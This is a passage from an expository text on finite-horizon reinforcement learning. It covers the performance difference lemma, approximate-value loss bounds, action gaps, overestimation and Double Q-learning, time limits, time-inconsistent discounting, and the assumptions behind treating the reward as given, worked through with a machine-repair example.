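*Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) uses the lemma in this form. The states and actions on the right-hand side are those that $\pi$ encounters, but the values are the optimal ones. Each mistake therefore contributes the loss that an otherwise optimal agent would incur by making it once, weighted by how often $\pi$ makes it. $Q^*$ already includes the mistake's effect on later states.

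We can check this with the myopic owner. From Worn on Wednesday, running loses $5.5 - 4 = 1.5$ on the first day, $3 - 2 = 1$ on the second and nothing on the third. These losses add up to 2.5, the difference between 5.5 and 3. From Good, the only mistake is on Thursday. It happens with probability 1/2 and loses 1, which accounts for the difference between 8.75 and 8.25.

The same cancellation works for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

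$$V^{\pi}_1(s_1) - V^{\pi'}_1(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[ \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big( Q^{\pi'}_h(s_h,a_h) - V^{\pi'}_h(s_h) \big) \Big].$$

*Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state the lemma, in the discounted setting, and calls versions for episodes of $H$ steps "ubiquitous". *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) includes one such version. That paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers.

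The general version also explains why acting greedily on the values of a poor policy improves it. If $\pi$ is greedy with respect to $Q^{\pi'}$, every term in the sum is at least zero, so $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi'$. Policy iteration evaluates the current policy, switches to the greedy one and repeats until nothing changes. Jamieson, in *CSE 542*, a course on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, notes that it can stop at an exactly optimal policy after finitely many rounds. In the machine example, one round starting from the always-run policy produces the optimal policy. Under the always-run policy, repairing a Worn machine is worth 5.5 on Wednesday and 3 on Thursday, while running it is worth 3 and 2, so the greedy policy repairs it on both days.

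### Acting on approximate values

An agent that learns from experience has only an estimate $\hat Q$ of the optimal action values. Suppose that each estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, so that $|\hat Q_h(s,a) - Q^*_h(s,a)| \le \delta$ at every step, state and action. Let $\hat a$ be the action that looks best and $a^*$ an action that is best. Then

$$Q^*_h(s,\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q_h(s,\hat a) - \delta \;\ge\; \hat Q_h(s,a^*) - \delta \;\ge\; Q^*_h(s,a^*) - 2\delta.$$

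The middle inequality holds because $\hat a$ has the highest estimate. The other two use the limit on the errors. So the agent loses at most $2\delta$ at each step, and by the performance difference lemma it loses at most

$$V^*_1(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}_1(s_1) \le 2H\delta$$

over the episode, where $\hat\pi$ is the greedy policy for $\hat Q$.

The bound cannot be smaller without further assumptions. Consider a task in which the state never changes and, at each of $H$ steps, one action earns $2\delta$ and the other earns nothing. If the estimates are too low by $\delta$ for the good action and too high by $\delta$ for the bad one, the two estimates are equal. An agent that breaks every tie in favor of the bad action earns exactly $2H\delta$ less than an optimal agent.

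If the agent instead has estimates of the state values, each within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$, and knows the reward and the transitions exactly, the loss is at most $2(H-1)\varepsilon$. The last step adds no loss because the agent knows that nothing follows it.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved the corresponding results for a process that never ends, with discount factor $\gamma$. Errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the state values cost at most

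$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

and errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the action values cost at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Their proof looks at the state where the greedy policy loses most. If that loss is $L$, the current choice accounts for at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ of it and the future for at most $\gamma L$, so $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$. Rearranging gives the bound. It improved on an earlier one by Bertsekas by a factor of $\gamma$. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the horizon, and the extra $\gamma$ appears for state values because their errors enter only from the next step on.

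These bounds are useful only when the error is very small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a 1% error in the value function causing a loss of up to 198%, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.99$, and calls the bound pessimistic but finite. However, if rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than 100% of the optimal value, so a bound of 198% adds no information. The finite-horizon bound has the same weakness. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $H$, and $2H\delta$ is below $H$ only if $\delta$ is below one half. For an episode of 100 steps, that is 0.5% of the largest possible total.

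The error $\delta$ is also unknown, since computing it would require $Q^*$. Singh and Yee suggest measuring how far the estimates are from satisfying the optimality equation. In a finite-horizon problem, suppose that $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ differs by at most $\beta$ from $r_h(s,a)$ plus the expected value of $\max_{a'} \hat Q_{h+1}(s',a')$, with $\hat Q_{H+1}=0$. The error is then at most $\beta$ at the last step, $2\beta$ at the step before, and so on back to $H\beta$ at step 1. The agent loses at most twice the error at each step, so it loses at most $H(H+1)\beta$ in total. This bound uses only quantities the agent can compute or estimate, but it grows with the square of the horizon.

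A policy that loses little total reward may still fail badly at the task. Singh and Yee describe a task whose only aim is to reach a goal. With heavy discounting, a policy that reaches the goal and one that never does can have nearly the same value. For instance, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a goal worth 1 that is 20 steps away, the two values differ by about one millionth. Singh and Yee advise designers to choose rewards and discount factors so that numerical errors of the expected size do not hide differences that matter.

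### The action gap

The bound $2H\delta$ assumes that the agent makes the worst possible mistake at every step. Often it makes none, because the best action is so much better than the others that the errors cannot change the order. The action gap measures this. For each step and state, it is the difference between the optimal value and the value of the best action that is not optimal:

$$\Delta_h(s) = V^*_h(s) - \max_{a:\, Q^*_h(s,a) < V^*_h(s)} Q^*_h(s,a).$$

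If all actions are optimal, there is nothing to get wrong and we can treat the gap as infinite.

Suppose the gap exceeds $2\delta$ at every step and state. A greedy choice loses at most $2\delta$, and any suboptimal choice loses at least the gap, so the agent's greedy policy is optimal even though its values are wrong.

For the machine, the gaps are as follows.

| Step | Good | Worn |
|---|---|---|
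| 1 (Wednesday) | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 (Thursday) | 3.5 | 1 |
| 3 (Friday) | 5 | 2 |

The smallest is 1, for a Worn machine on Thursday. If every estimate is off by less than 0.5, the owner still makes the right choice every day. With errors of up to 0.4, the owner therefore loses nothing, although the general bound allows a loss of 2.4. With errors of up to 0.6, the only mistake the owner could make is running a Worn machine on Thursday. Starting from Good on Wednesday, the owner would lose 0.5 on average from this mistake, far less than the 3.6 the general bound allows.

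*Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) uses the same condition for learning from a fixed record of past behaviour. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap in the true values and $\delta$ the largest approximation error. If $2\delta < \Delta$, the approximate values keep a gap of at least $\Delta - 2\delta$, so an algorithm can search only among value functions with a gap of that size. This requires knowing $\Delta$ and $\delta$ in advance, which is a strong assumption.

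*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) observes that a small gap between action values makes mistakes more likely but less harmful, while a large gap does the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that the greedy policy loses value mainly when the gap and the noise are similar in size. A simple calculation with two actions supports this. Suppose the error in the estimated difference between their values is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected loss is the gap times the probability of choosing the wrong action. It is about $0.05\sigma$ for a gap of $0.1\sigma$, about $0.17\sigma$ for a gap of $0.75\sigma$, and only $0.004\sigma$ for a gap of $3\sigma$.

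Small gaps between action values make learning slower, because the learner needs more data to tell the actions apart. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) includes a bound on the learner's accumulated over-optimism that has the smallest gap in the denominator, so halving that gap doubles that part of the bound.

### Why the maximum favours overestimates

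So far it has not mattered whether the errors are positive or negative. But an agent that takes a maximum over noisy estimates is more likely to pick one that is too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error of $+1$ or $-1$ at even odds. Each estimate is right on average. The larger of the two is $-1$ only if both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is $+1$. Its average is therefore

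$$\tfrac34(1) + \tfrac14(-1) = 0.5.$$

With ten such actions, the average is 0.998.

This does harm when the maximum is used to compute values at the step before, though not in the state itself, where both actions are equally good. Each time Q-learning observes a transition to $s'$, it moves its estimate $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ towards $r_h(s,a) + \max_{a'} \hat Q_{h+1}(s',a')$, which contains the inflated maximum. Suppose that one step earlier the agent can either collect a guaranteed 0.3 and stop, or move to the state with the two worthless actions. Three times out of four that state appears to be worth 1, and the agent gives up the 0.3. With only one action there, it would make this mistake half the time. If the agent faces a series of similar choices with new errors at each step, each step adds another 0.5 to the overestimate. The 2016 work on information-theoretic methods notes that bias can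 spread between states in this way until even an action with a large gap looks optimal, because it leads to a region where the estimates are much too high.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect as a main cause of failures that they and others had met in practice. They studied agents that use a function approximator, such as a neural network, to generalize from the states they have seen to similar ones, which introduces errors. If $n$ actions have the same true value and their errors are independent and uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the maximum is too high by

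$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average, before discounting. For five actions, this is two thirds of the largest possible error. The effect vanishes if the action gap exceeds $2\varepsilon$, because the maximum is then always the best action's own estimate, which is right on average. Thrun and Schwartz expected the effect to be large in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and smaller in games, where there are often few good moves.

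Discounting makes the problem worse if the only reward is at a distant goal. Far from the goal, neighbouring states have nearly equal values, so a small overestimate can reverse their order. For a goal reward of 1, a path of 60 steps and five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning is expected to fail if $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.0094. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle. Their best approximator failed completely with a discount factor of 0.98. One of the neural networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. The calculation assumes independent, uniform errors and deterministic transitions. The experiment violated many of its assumptions, so the two agree only in a general way.

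A standard correction is double estimation, which van Hasselt proposed in *Double Q-learning* in 2010. He compares the overestimate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize. The remedy is to use one set of data to choose the action and another to value it. Double Q-learning keeps two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$. To update $Q^A$, it finds the best next action according to $Q^A$ but takes that action's value from $Q^B$:

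$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q^A_{h+1}(s',a'), \qquad \text{target} = r_h(s,a) + Q^B_{h+1}(s',a^*).$$

Updates to $Q^B$ swap the roles, and the algorithm picks at random which table to update. If an action's value in $Q^A$ is too high by chance, its value in $Q^B$ is no more likely to be too high than too low. In the example with two worthless actions, the average estimate is therefore 0 instead of 0.5.

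The double estimate can be too low when the actions differ in value. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, with the same errors of $\pm 1$. The worse action has the higher estimate in the first table a quarter of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.75. The ordinary maximum averages 1.25, and the true maximum is 1. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low on average whenever a suboptimal action might be chosen. He does not claim that the method fully solves the problem.

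Double estimation also doubles the memory required, and each table learns from only about half the observations. For a simple average, halving the data raises the standard error by about 40%. But van Hasselt argues that Double Q-learning is no less data-efficient than Q-learning, because the agent can use both tables when it acts. With enough data, both methods converge to $Q^*$ if the agent stores the values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state and reduces the size of its updates at a suitable rate. Thrun and Schwartz had suggested other remedies, such as relying more on rewards observed over several steps and less on estimated values, or subtracting an estimate of the bias, which requires knowing roughly how large the bias is.

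## What the time index on the reward does

The owner repairs a Worn machine on Thursday but runs it on Friday, although the reward for each action is the same on both days. An optimal policy can therefore depend on the step even if the reward does not. The index on $r_h$ allows the reward to change from step to step also.

### Deadlines, final payments and discounting

A fixed reward $r(s,a)$ is the same for delivering a parcel at step 2 as at step 20. With a time index, the designer can set a deadline by giving a reward of 10 for a delivery by step 5 and nothing afterwards. Chen and colleagues also let the transition probabilities vary with the step, so the model can include a shop that locks its doors after step 5.

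A designer can also use the index to add a final payment. Suppose the owner leases the machine and receives a refund $b$ for returning it Good on Saturday morning. The refund depends on what happens after Friday's action, so its expected value goes into Friday's reward:

$$r_3(s,a) = r(s,a) + b\,P(\text{Good} \mid s,a).$$

Repairing a Worn machine on Friday now earns $b-1$ and running it earns 1, so the owner should repair it if $b$ exceeds 2. Setting $V^*_4(\text{Good}) = b$ instead of 0 has the same effect. With $b = 10/3$, Good is worth $10/3$ more than Worn every morning, and each extra day adds $7/3$ to both values. The owner then acts every day, including Friday, as if the week had no end.

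Discounting is another special case, with $r_h(s,a) = \gamma^{h-1} r(s,a)$. To recover the usual discounted equation, let $U_h(s) = V^*_h(s)/\gamma^{h-1}$ and divide both sides of the optimality equation by $\gamma^{h-1}$:

$$U_h(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, U_{h+1}(s') \Big].$$

Dividing by a positive number does not change which action is best. For a Worn machine on Thursday, repair is better if $-1+4\gamma > 1+\gamma$, which holds when $\gamma$ is above $2/3$. For an owner who discounts more heavily, with $\gamma$ below $2/3$, running the machine is better.

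### The clock as part of the state

We can remove the index by putting the clock into the state. Let the new state be the pair $(s,h)$, with reward and transitions

$$\bar r\big((s,h),a\big) = r_h(s,a), \qquad \bar P\big((s',h+1) \mid (s,h),a\big) = P_h(s' \mid s,a).$$

After step $H$, every action leads to a terminal state that gives zero reward. The new problem has a single fixed reward function and $H$ times as many states, plus the terminal one. The three-day machine has six nonterminal states, such as "Worn on Thursday". *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a stack of MDPs in which every action moves the agent to the next one.

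Planning takes no more computation in this form. A state at step $h$ can only lead to states at step $h+1$, so if we skip the impossible transitions, backward induction still takes on the order of $HS^2A$ operations. Learning can take more experience, because an agent with a separate table for each step may learn nothing about one step from what happens at another. If the rewards and transitions are the same at every step, one observation can update the tables for several steps at once. Pardo and colleagues note that an algorithm proposed by Harada in 1997 relies on such updates, and that they are not possible if the rewards or transitions change with time.

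### Why behaviour changes near the end

An agent should give up reward now only if enough steps remain to collect more later. MIT's notes give the example of an agent that can reach a reward of 5 in one step or 100 in two. It should go for the 100 if two steps are left, but take the 5 if only one is left.

A late change in behaviour can also involve taking more risk. *Markov Decision Problems*, a draft textbook chapter, gives the example of a hockey team that is losing with seconds left and replaces its goalie with an extra attacker. This would generally be very unwise at the start of the game. Pardo and colleagues built a task with a similar trade-off, in which a car is stuck in a queue and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches an exit in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 chance of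 a collision that ends the episode.

Suppose that the car is one place from the exit and that a failed attempt without a collision leaves it where it was. With one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for staying in the queue. With two steps left, it is better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails. This succeeds with probability $0.5 + 0.5(0.8) = 0.9$, while overtaking immediately succeeds with probability $0.8 + 0.1(0.8) = 0.88$.

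These effects occur only when the agent can tell that the end is approaching. *Markov Decision Problems* interprets the discount factor $\gamma$ as the agent's chance of surviving each step, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ its expected lifetime is ten steps. An owner who knows that he has exactly ten days should run a Worn machine on the tenth. If instead there is a 10% chance every night that the machine is stolen, the expected time remaining is the same every morning he still has it, and he should always repair it when it is Worn.

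### When the agent cannot see the clock

Suppose the owner of the three-day machine loses track of the day and must use the same rule every morning. Repairing a Worn machine is right on Wednesday and Thursday but wrong on Friday. If the machine starts Worn, the rule "run if Good, repair if Worn" earns $-1$ on Wednesday, 4 on Thursday and an average of $\tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(-1) = 1.5$ on Friday. The total is 4.5, and no other deterministic rule that ignores the day does better. If the owner knew the day, the best rule would earn 5.5.

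Hiding the clock also invalidates some of the earlier results about optimal policies. An owner who repairs a Worn machine with probability $p$ each morning, and always runs a Good one, earns

$$3 + 1.5p + 2p^2 - 2p^3$$

on average from Worn. This is largest at $p \approx 0.93$, where it is about 4.52, so randomizing now helps slightly. From Good, the same owner earns $8.25 - p + p^2$, which is largest if he never or always repairs. The best rule therefore depends on the starting state, whereas with a visible clock a single policy is best from every state. The proof of that result assumed that the agent sees everything relevant to the future, which now includes the day.

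If episodes always have the same length, an agent with memory can make up for not observing the time by counting the steps since the start, as Pardo and colleagues point out. But many learning algorithms choose actions from the current observation alone, and the standard benchmarks that Pardo and colleagues examined stopped episodes at a fixed limit without including the time in the observation.

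A hidden time limit can also distort what an agent learns. Q-learning moves its estimate towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, but if the time limit ends the episode, the target is the reward alone. An agent that cannot observe the time gets both targets for what looks like the same situation, and its estimate settles between them. The agent's policy affects how often it reaches the limit in a given state, so the mix of targets changes as the agent learns.

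Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this with a grid in which the agent has three steps to reach a goal with a reward of 50 or another with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, and standing still gives 0. An agent that knows how much time is left stays put if it cannot reach a goal in time. An agent that doesn't know always heads for the nearest goal. For this second agent, the squares next to the larger goal have a value of 49. Further away, the time limit interrupts about a third of moves, so each extra square multiplies the value by about two thirds and subtracts 1. With their discount factor of 0.99, this gives values of 31, 20 and 12 for squares two, three and four moves away. The value four moves away should be 0, since the agent cannot reach the goal in three steps.

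In this task the best policy does not need a clock, because every episode starts with three steps left and the starting square determines whether a goal is within reach. The agent fails only because its training data are inconsistent. In another of their tasks, the agent does need a clock. It can wait for a reward of 0, or jump once for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 at every remaining step. It should jump at the last step. If it sees only its current state and the episode has three or more steps, the best it can do is never jump.

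### Time limits in trained agents

To test whether this matters in practice, Pardo and colleagues trained simulated robots on 19 standard control tasks with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. They added the remaining time, scaled from −1 to 1, to the input of one version of the agent and left the other version's input unchanged. Every comparison used the same ten random seeds. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, except for one task with a limit of 50.

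The agents that could observe the time did better on several tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two versions often improved together at first, but then the standard agent levelled off. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to the standard agent's own progress, since a robot that falls over less often reaches the time limit more often. Without discounting, the standard agent often failed drastically, as one would expect, because the rewards cut off by the limit then count in full. On a pendulum-balancing task, the agent that could observe the time learned that the expected reward falls as time runs out, while the standard agent learned a single average value.

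A one-legged hopping robot was rewarded for moving forward in episodes limited to 300 steps. With a clock in its input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the episode had continued. The dive is optimal if the task really ends at step 300, but it is a mistake if the designer wanted a robot that can keep hopping and set the limit only to restart training from varied positions.

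For that second purpose, Pardo and colleagues propose a different correction. If the time limit cuts an episode short, the agent adds the estimated value of the state it has reached, as though the episode had continued. If the episode ends for a reason within the task, such as a fall, the agent adds nothing. This works like the refund of $10/3$ for the machine, except that the agent has to estimate the amount. A hopper trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

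The correction also helped agents that learn from a store of past experience. In a grid task from earlier work by Zhang and Sutton, a larger store had made learning much worse. With time limits handled properly, the size of the store had almost no effect.

Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents that can't observe the time often perform reasonably well. The time limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, heavy discounting may hide the conflict, or the observations may contain clues to the time, such as the distance covered. All their deep learning results come from one algorithm on simulated tasks, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is elsewhere.

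### Time and history

A reward can depend on the step without depending on the past. With a delivery deadline, the agent needs to know the time but not what it did earlier. If a customer instead pays 10 for the first delivery and nothing for later ones, the reward for delivering today depends on whether the agent has already delivered, not on the time.

Suppose a customer pays 10 if the agent delivers at least once in two days. There is a single state, and each day the agent either delivers or waits. No time-indexed reward $r_h(s,a)$ can express this payment. To see why, compare two agents. The first tosses a coin and delivers on both days or on neither. The second tosses a coin to choose the one day on which it delivers. Both deliver with probability ½ on each day, so they have the same occupancy measure. Expected total reward depends only on the occupancy measure, so any choice of $r_1$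 and $r_2$ gives the two agents the same value. But the customer pays the first agent 5 on average and the second 10.

The remedy is to add one bit to the state that records whether a delivery has taken place. The reward is then 10 for delivering if the bit is 0, and nothing otherwise. This doubles the number of states, and no clock is needed. If the customer also sets a deadline, the agent needs both the bit and the clock, which gives $2HS$ states. With ten customers who each pay for their first delivery, the state needs ten bits, which multiplies the number of states by 1,024.

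How much history the state must contain depends on the reward. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings running. Here the state only has to record the previous meal. In the worst case, the reward depends on everything that has happened, and the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon, whereas adding the time step to the state only multiplies that number by $H$.

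### Plans that the agent will not keep

The recursion works however the reward depends on the step, but if a reward's weight depends on how far it is from the agent's current step, the recursion works only in one special case.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 4 at step 2 or wait and take 6 at step 3. At every step, it values an immediate reward in full and any later reward at half. At step 1, both rewards are in the future, so taking the 4 is worth 2 and waiting is worth 3, and the agent plans to wait. At step 2, the 4 is immediate and counts in full, while the 6 is still worth only 3, so the agent takes the 4. It abandons its plan without having learned anything new, so it is time-inconsistent, like the earlier agent that disliked variance.

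Backward induction works because the value computed for step 2 is also what the agent at step 1 wants to maximize from step 2 on. In this example the agent ranks the options differently at the two steps, so no single $V^*_2$ works at both. If the designer instead fixes a weight for each step, say 1 for step 1 and ½ for steps 2 and 3, the agent compares 2 with 3 at both steps and waits.

Strotz (1955) based his analysis in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* on this distinction. A man may give weight to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, or because of how many months away it is. The weight based on the date stays the same as the day approaches, while the weight based on delay changes. Strotz showed that if weights depend on delay, a person will in general keep to his plans only if he discounts at a constant rate, as with $\gamma^t$. Only a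 constant rate makes the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 the same in 1956 as in 1957.

Lattimore and Hutter give the general condition. Let $w^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$w^k_t = \alpha_k\, w^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

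Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best plan unchanged. But if the ratio between two weights changes, the order of some pair of rewards changes too. In the example, the weights on steps 2 and 3 are ½ and ½ at step 1 but 1 and ½ at step 2. A time-indexed reward always meets the condition because its weights never change.

The condition also implies that an agent with a fixed last step is consistent, while one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is not, because its last step keeps moving. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 one step later, 3/4 after that, and so on. If it looks only two steps ahead, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. With a fixed lifetime of ten steps, it would wait until the tenth and collect 10/11. Game-playing programs commonly search to a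 fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare there, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

For an inconsistent agent, "optimal" no longer has a clear meaning. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three possible meanings. A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. A naive agent makes the best plan at every step and wrongly assumes it will follow that plan. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will actually do later and chooses its best action given that prediction.

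They illustrate the definitions with a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising costs 16 a step later, and the benefit, worth 30, comes a step after that. The agent divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$, a form of hyperbolic discounting. At the start, joining and exercising is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, which beats the 0 from going home. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so going home is better. The resolute agent joins and exercises anyway. The naive agent joins and then goes home, losing 1. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it never joins.

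Backward induction with a time-indexed reward produces the resolute agent. If $d(t)$ is the weight for a delay of $t$ steps, setting $r_h(s,a) = d(h-1)\,r(s,a)$ weights each reward by its delay from step 1, even when the agent is choosing at a later step. Skalse and Abate show that such a policy may need access to the current time step, because the right action in a state can depend on when the agent gets there. With exponential discounting, the three definitions give the same policies.

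People often know that they will break their plans, and Strotz pointed out that they pay to bind themselves. He admitted to taking his own salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although this lost him some interest. The agent choosing between 4 and 6 would likewise give up as much as 1 unit of reward at step 1 to remove its option of taking the 4.

This complicates the idea of an intended reward. If the designer's preferences shift in this way, the designer at step 1 and the designer at step 2 want different policies, and a single $r$ can represent only one of them. Strotz compared the problem to weighing the interests of different people. Observing someone's behaviour may not identify the intended reward either. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly all environments, the behaviour of an agent with non-exponential discounting does not reveal enough about its reward function to determine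 the best policy under exponential discounting, unless the two discount functions give the same relative weight to the next step.

### The horizon as a design choice

Choosing $H$ amounts to setting the specified reward $\hat r_h$ to zero at every later step. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) makes this explicit by defining an agent's lifetime as the period whose outcomes the agent cares about, and supposing that it then retires. If the designer cares about what happens after step $H$, an agent that is optimal for $\hat r$ will still accept any loss after that step in exchange for any gain in $\hat r$ before it ends.

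Suppose the machine's owner plans each five-day week separately, and the machine stays as it is over the weekend. His plan is optimal for $H = 5$, so he never repairs the machine on a Friday. In the long run, it is Good on only 10 of every 31 Mondays, and he earns about 11.19 a week. If he repaired it whenever it was Worn, he would earn $5 \times 7/3 \approx 11.67$ a week. The daily reward is correct in both cases, so the loss comes entirely from planning only to the end of each week.

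A longer horizon can have drawbacks. It takes more computation, increases the effect of estimation errors and loses the protection that a short horizon gives against reward hacking. It can also lead to the wrong action, since an owner who really will scrap the machine on Friday evening should not repair it that morning. Lattimore and Hutter note that a fixed lifetime is difficult to use in practice because it has to be known in advance.

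The owner can keep the five-day horizon and still avoid the loss by adding a final payment between 2 and 6 for a machine that is Good on Saturday. He would then repair a Worn machine and run a Good one on every day of the week. With a payment above 6, he would put off Thursday's repair until Friday. But to choose a payment between 2 and 6, he needs at least a rough idea of what a Good machine will be worth the following week, which the five-day problem leaves out.

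## Why analyses of optimal agents take the reward as given

A policy is optimal only with respect to a particular reward function and environment. For example, an optimal agent repairs a Worn machine on Thursday if the reward is the owner's earnings, but not if the reward is 1 for every day the machine runs. Theorems about optimal agents are therefore conditional: if the agent maximizes the expected total of $r$ under the transition probabilities $P$, then it behaves in a certain way.

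Any deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal for some reward. Let the reward be 1 whenever the agent takes the action $\pi_h(s)$ and 0 otherwise. Then $\pi$ gets a total reward of $H$, the most any policy can get. If the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal. So to predict anything from the fact that an agent is optimal, we have to assume something about its reward, and the simplest approach is to take the reward as given.

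Chen and colleagues do so openly, with rewards that are deterministic, between 0 and 1 and "fully known to the learner". Many of their results state how many samples a learner needs before its policy $\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$V_1^{*}(\rho) - V_1^{\pi}(\rho) \le \varepsilon.$$

A given reward fixes $V_1^*$, the value against which the learner's shortfall is measured. Because the learner knows the reward, this shortfall comes only from what it does not know about the transitions, which is the difficulty Chen and colleagues want to measure. The fixed reward range makes $\varepsilon$ meaningful, since multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the shortfall by ten without changing which policies are best.

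### What "given" assumes

Taking the reward as given combines at least six assumptions, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The reward is one number | The owner cares about earnings and safety but cannot trade one against the other |
| It depends only on the step, state and action | A customer pays for the first delivery only |
| The planner knows it | A contractor runs the machine without knowing what its output sells for |
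| It is fixed in advance | The owner changes his mind on Thursday |
| The agent cannot alter it | A controller rewires the meter that reports the earnings |
| It is what the designer wants | The boat-racing agent scores highly and loses the race |

Backward induction relies on the first five assumptions. Taking a maximum over actions requires each action's value to be a single number. If the reward depended on the past, $V^*_{h+1}(s')$ would depend on how the agent reached $s'$. The planner needs to know the reward to compute these values, and the reward must stay fixed because Wednesday's calculation uses the values for Thursday and Friday. If the agent could alter the reward function, later rewards would depend on earlier actions, unless the state recorded which function was in force.

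The derivation does not depend on the reward being what the designer wants, so every line of the proof remains true if we replace $r$ with $\hat r$. Suppose the owner forgets that a Worn machine earns less, and specifies a reward of 4 for running the machine in either condition. Backward induction then gives a policy of running it every day, for a total of 12 under $\hat r$ from either state. This policy is optimal for $\hat r$, but starting from Worn, the owner actually earns 3 instead of 5.5, like the myopic owner earlier.

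Rewards that people give in person often break several assumptions at once. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that such rewards tend to depend on the learner's entire policy rather than on its current state. For example, a teacher may praise a beginner for an attempt that would earn an expert nothing, so the reward for the same action in the same state changes as the agent improves.

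### The case for the assumption

The best argument for taking the reward as given is that the results then hold for every reward. An analyst can apply them to $\hat r$ to predict what an agent will do, then evaluate the resulting policy under $r$ to find its value to the designer. The example above got 12 and 3 this way. A theory that assumed a particular account of what designers want would be less useful for studying how they specify the wrong reward.

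Taking the reward as given also helps with diagnosis. If a controller keeps running a Worn machine, it may have planned badly, or running may be optimal under the specified reward. We can tell which by comparing its actions with the optimal actions for $\hat r$. Better planning would help only if the controller planned badly.

Abel and colleagues divide the work between two characters, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function for it, and Bob, who learns to maximize that function. They suggest treating reward as a way to express a task rather than as the definition of one. This leaves open whether a suitable reward function exists for Alice's task.

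Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis says that one does. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* turns this into a mathematical statement and finds the exact conditions under which it is true. A goal becomes a ranking of lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to histories, and a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A reward function that depends only on the latest observation and action (a Markov reward) expresses the goal if it ranks all lotteries in the same way. Such a function exists if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms:

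- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some weighted coin makes the designer indifferent between B and a toss between A and C.
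- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility $u$ for each history such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can already define a reward from this utility by rewarding the agent with the change in $u$ at every step. But this reward may depend on the entire history, so the agent, or whoever rewards it, might have to remember everything.

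The fifth axiom removes the dependence on history. With $\gamma(t) = 1$, it says that the designer is indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives A with the step $t$ in front, or B. The other gives B with $t$ in front, or A. Writing $tA$ for A with $t$ in front, equal expected utilities mean

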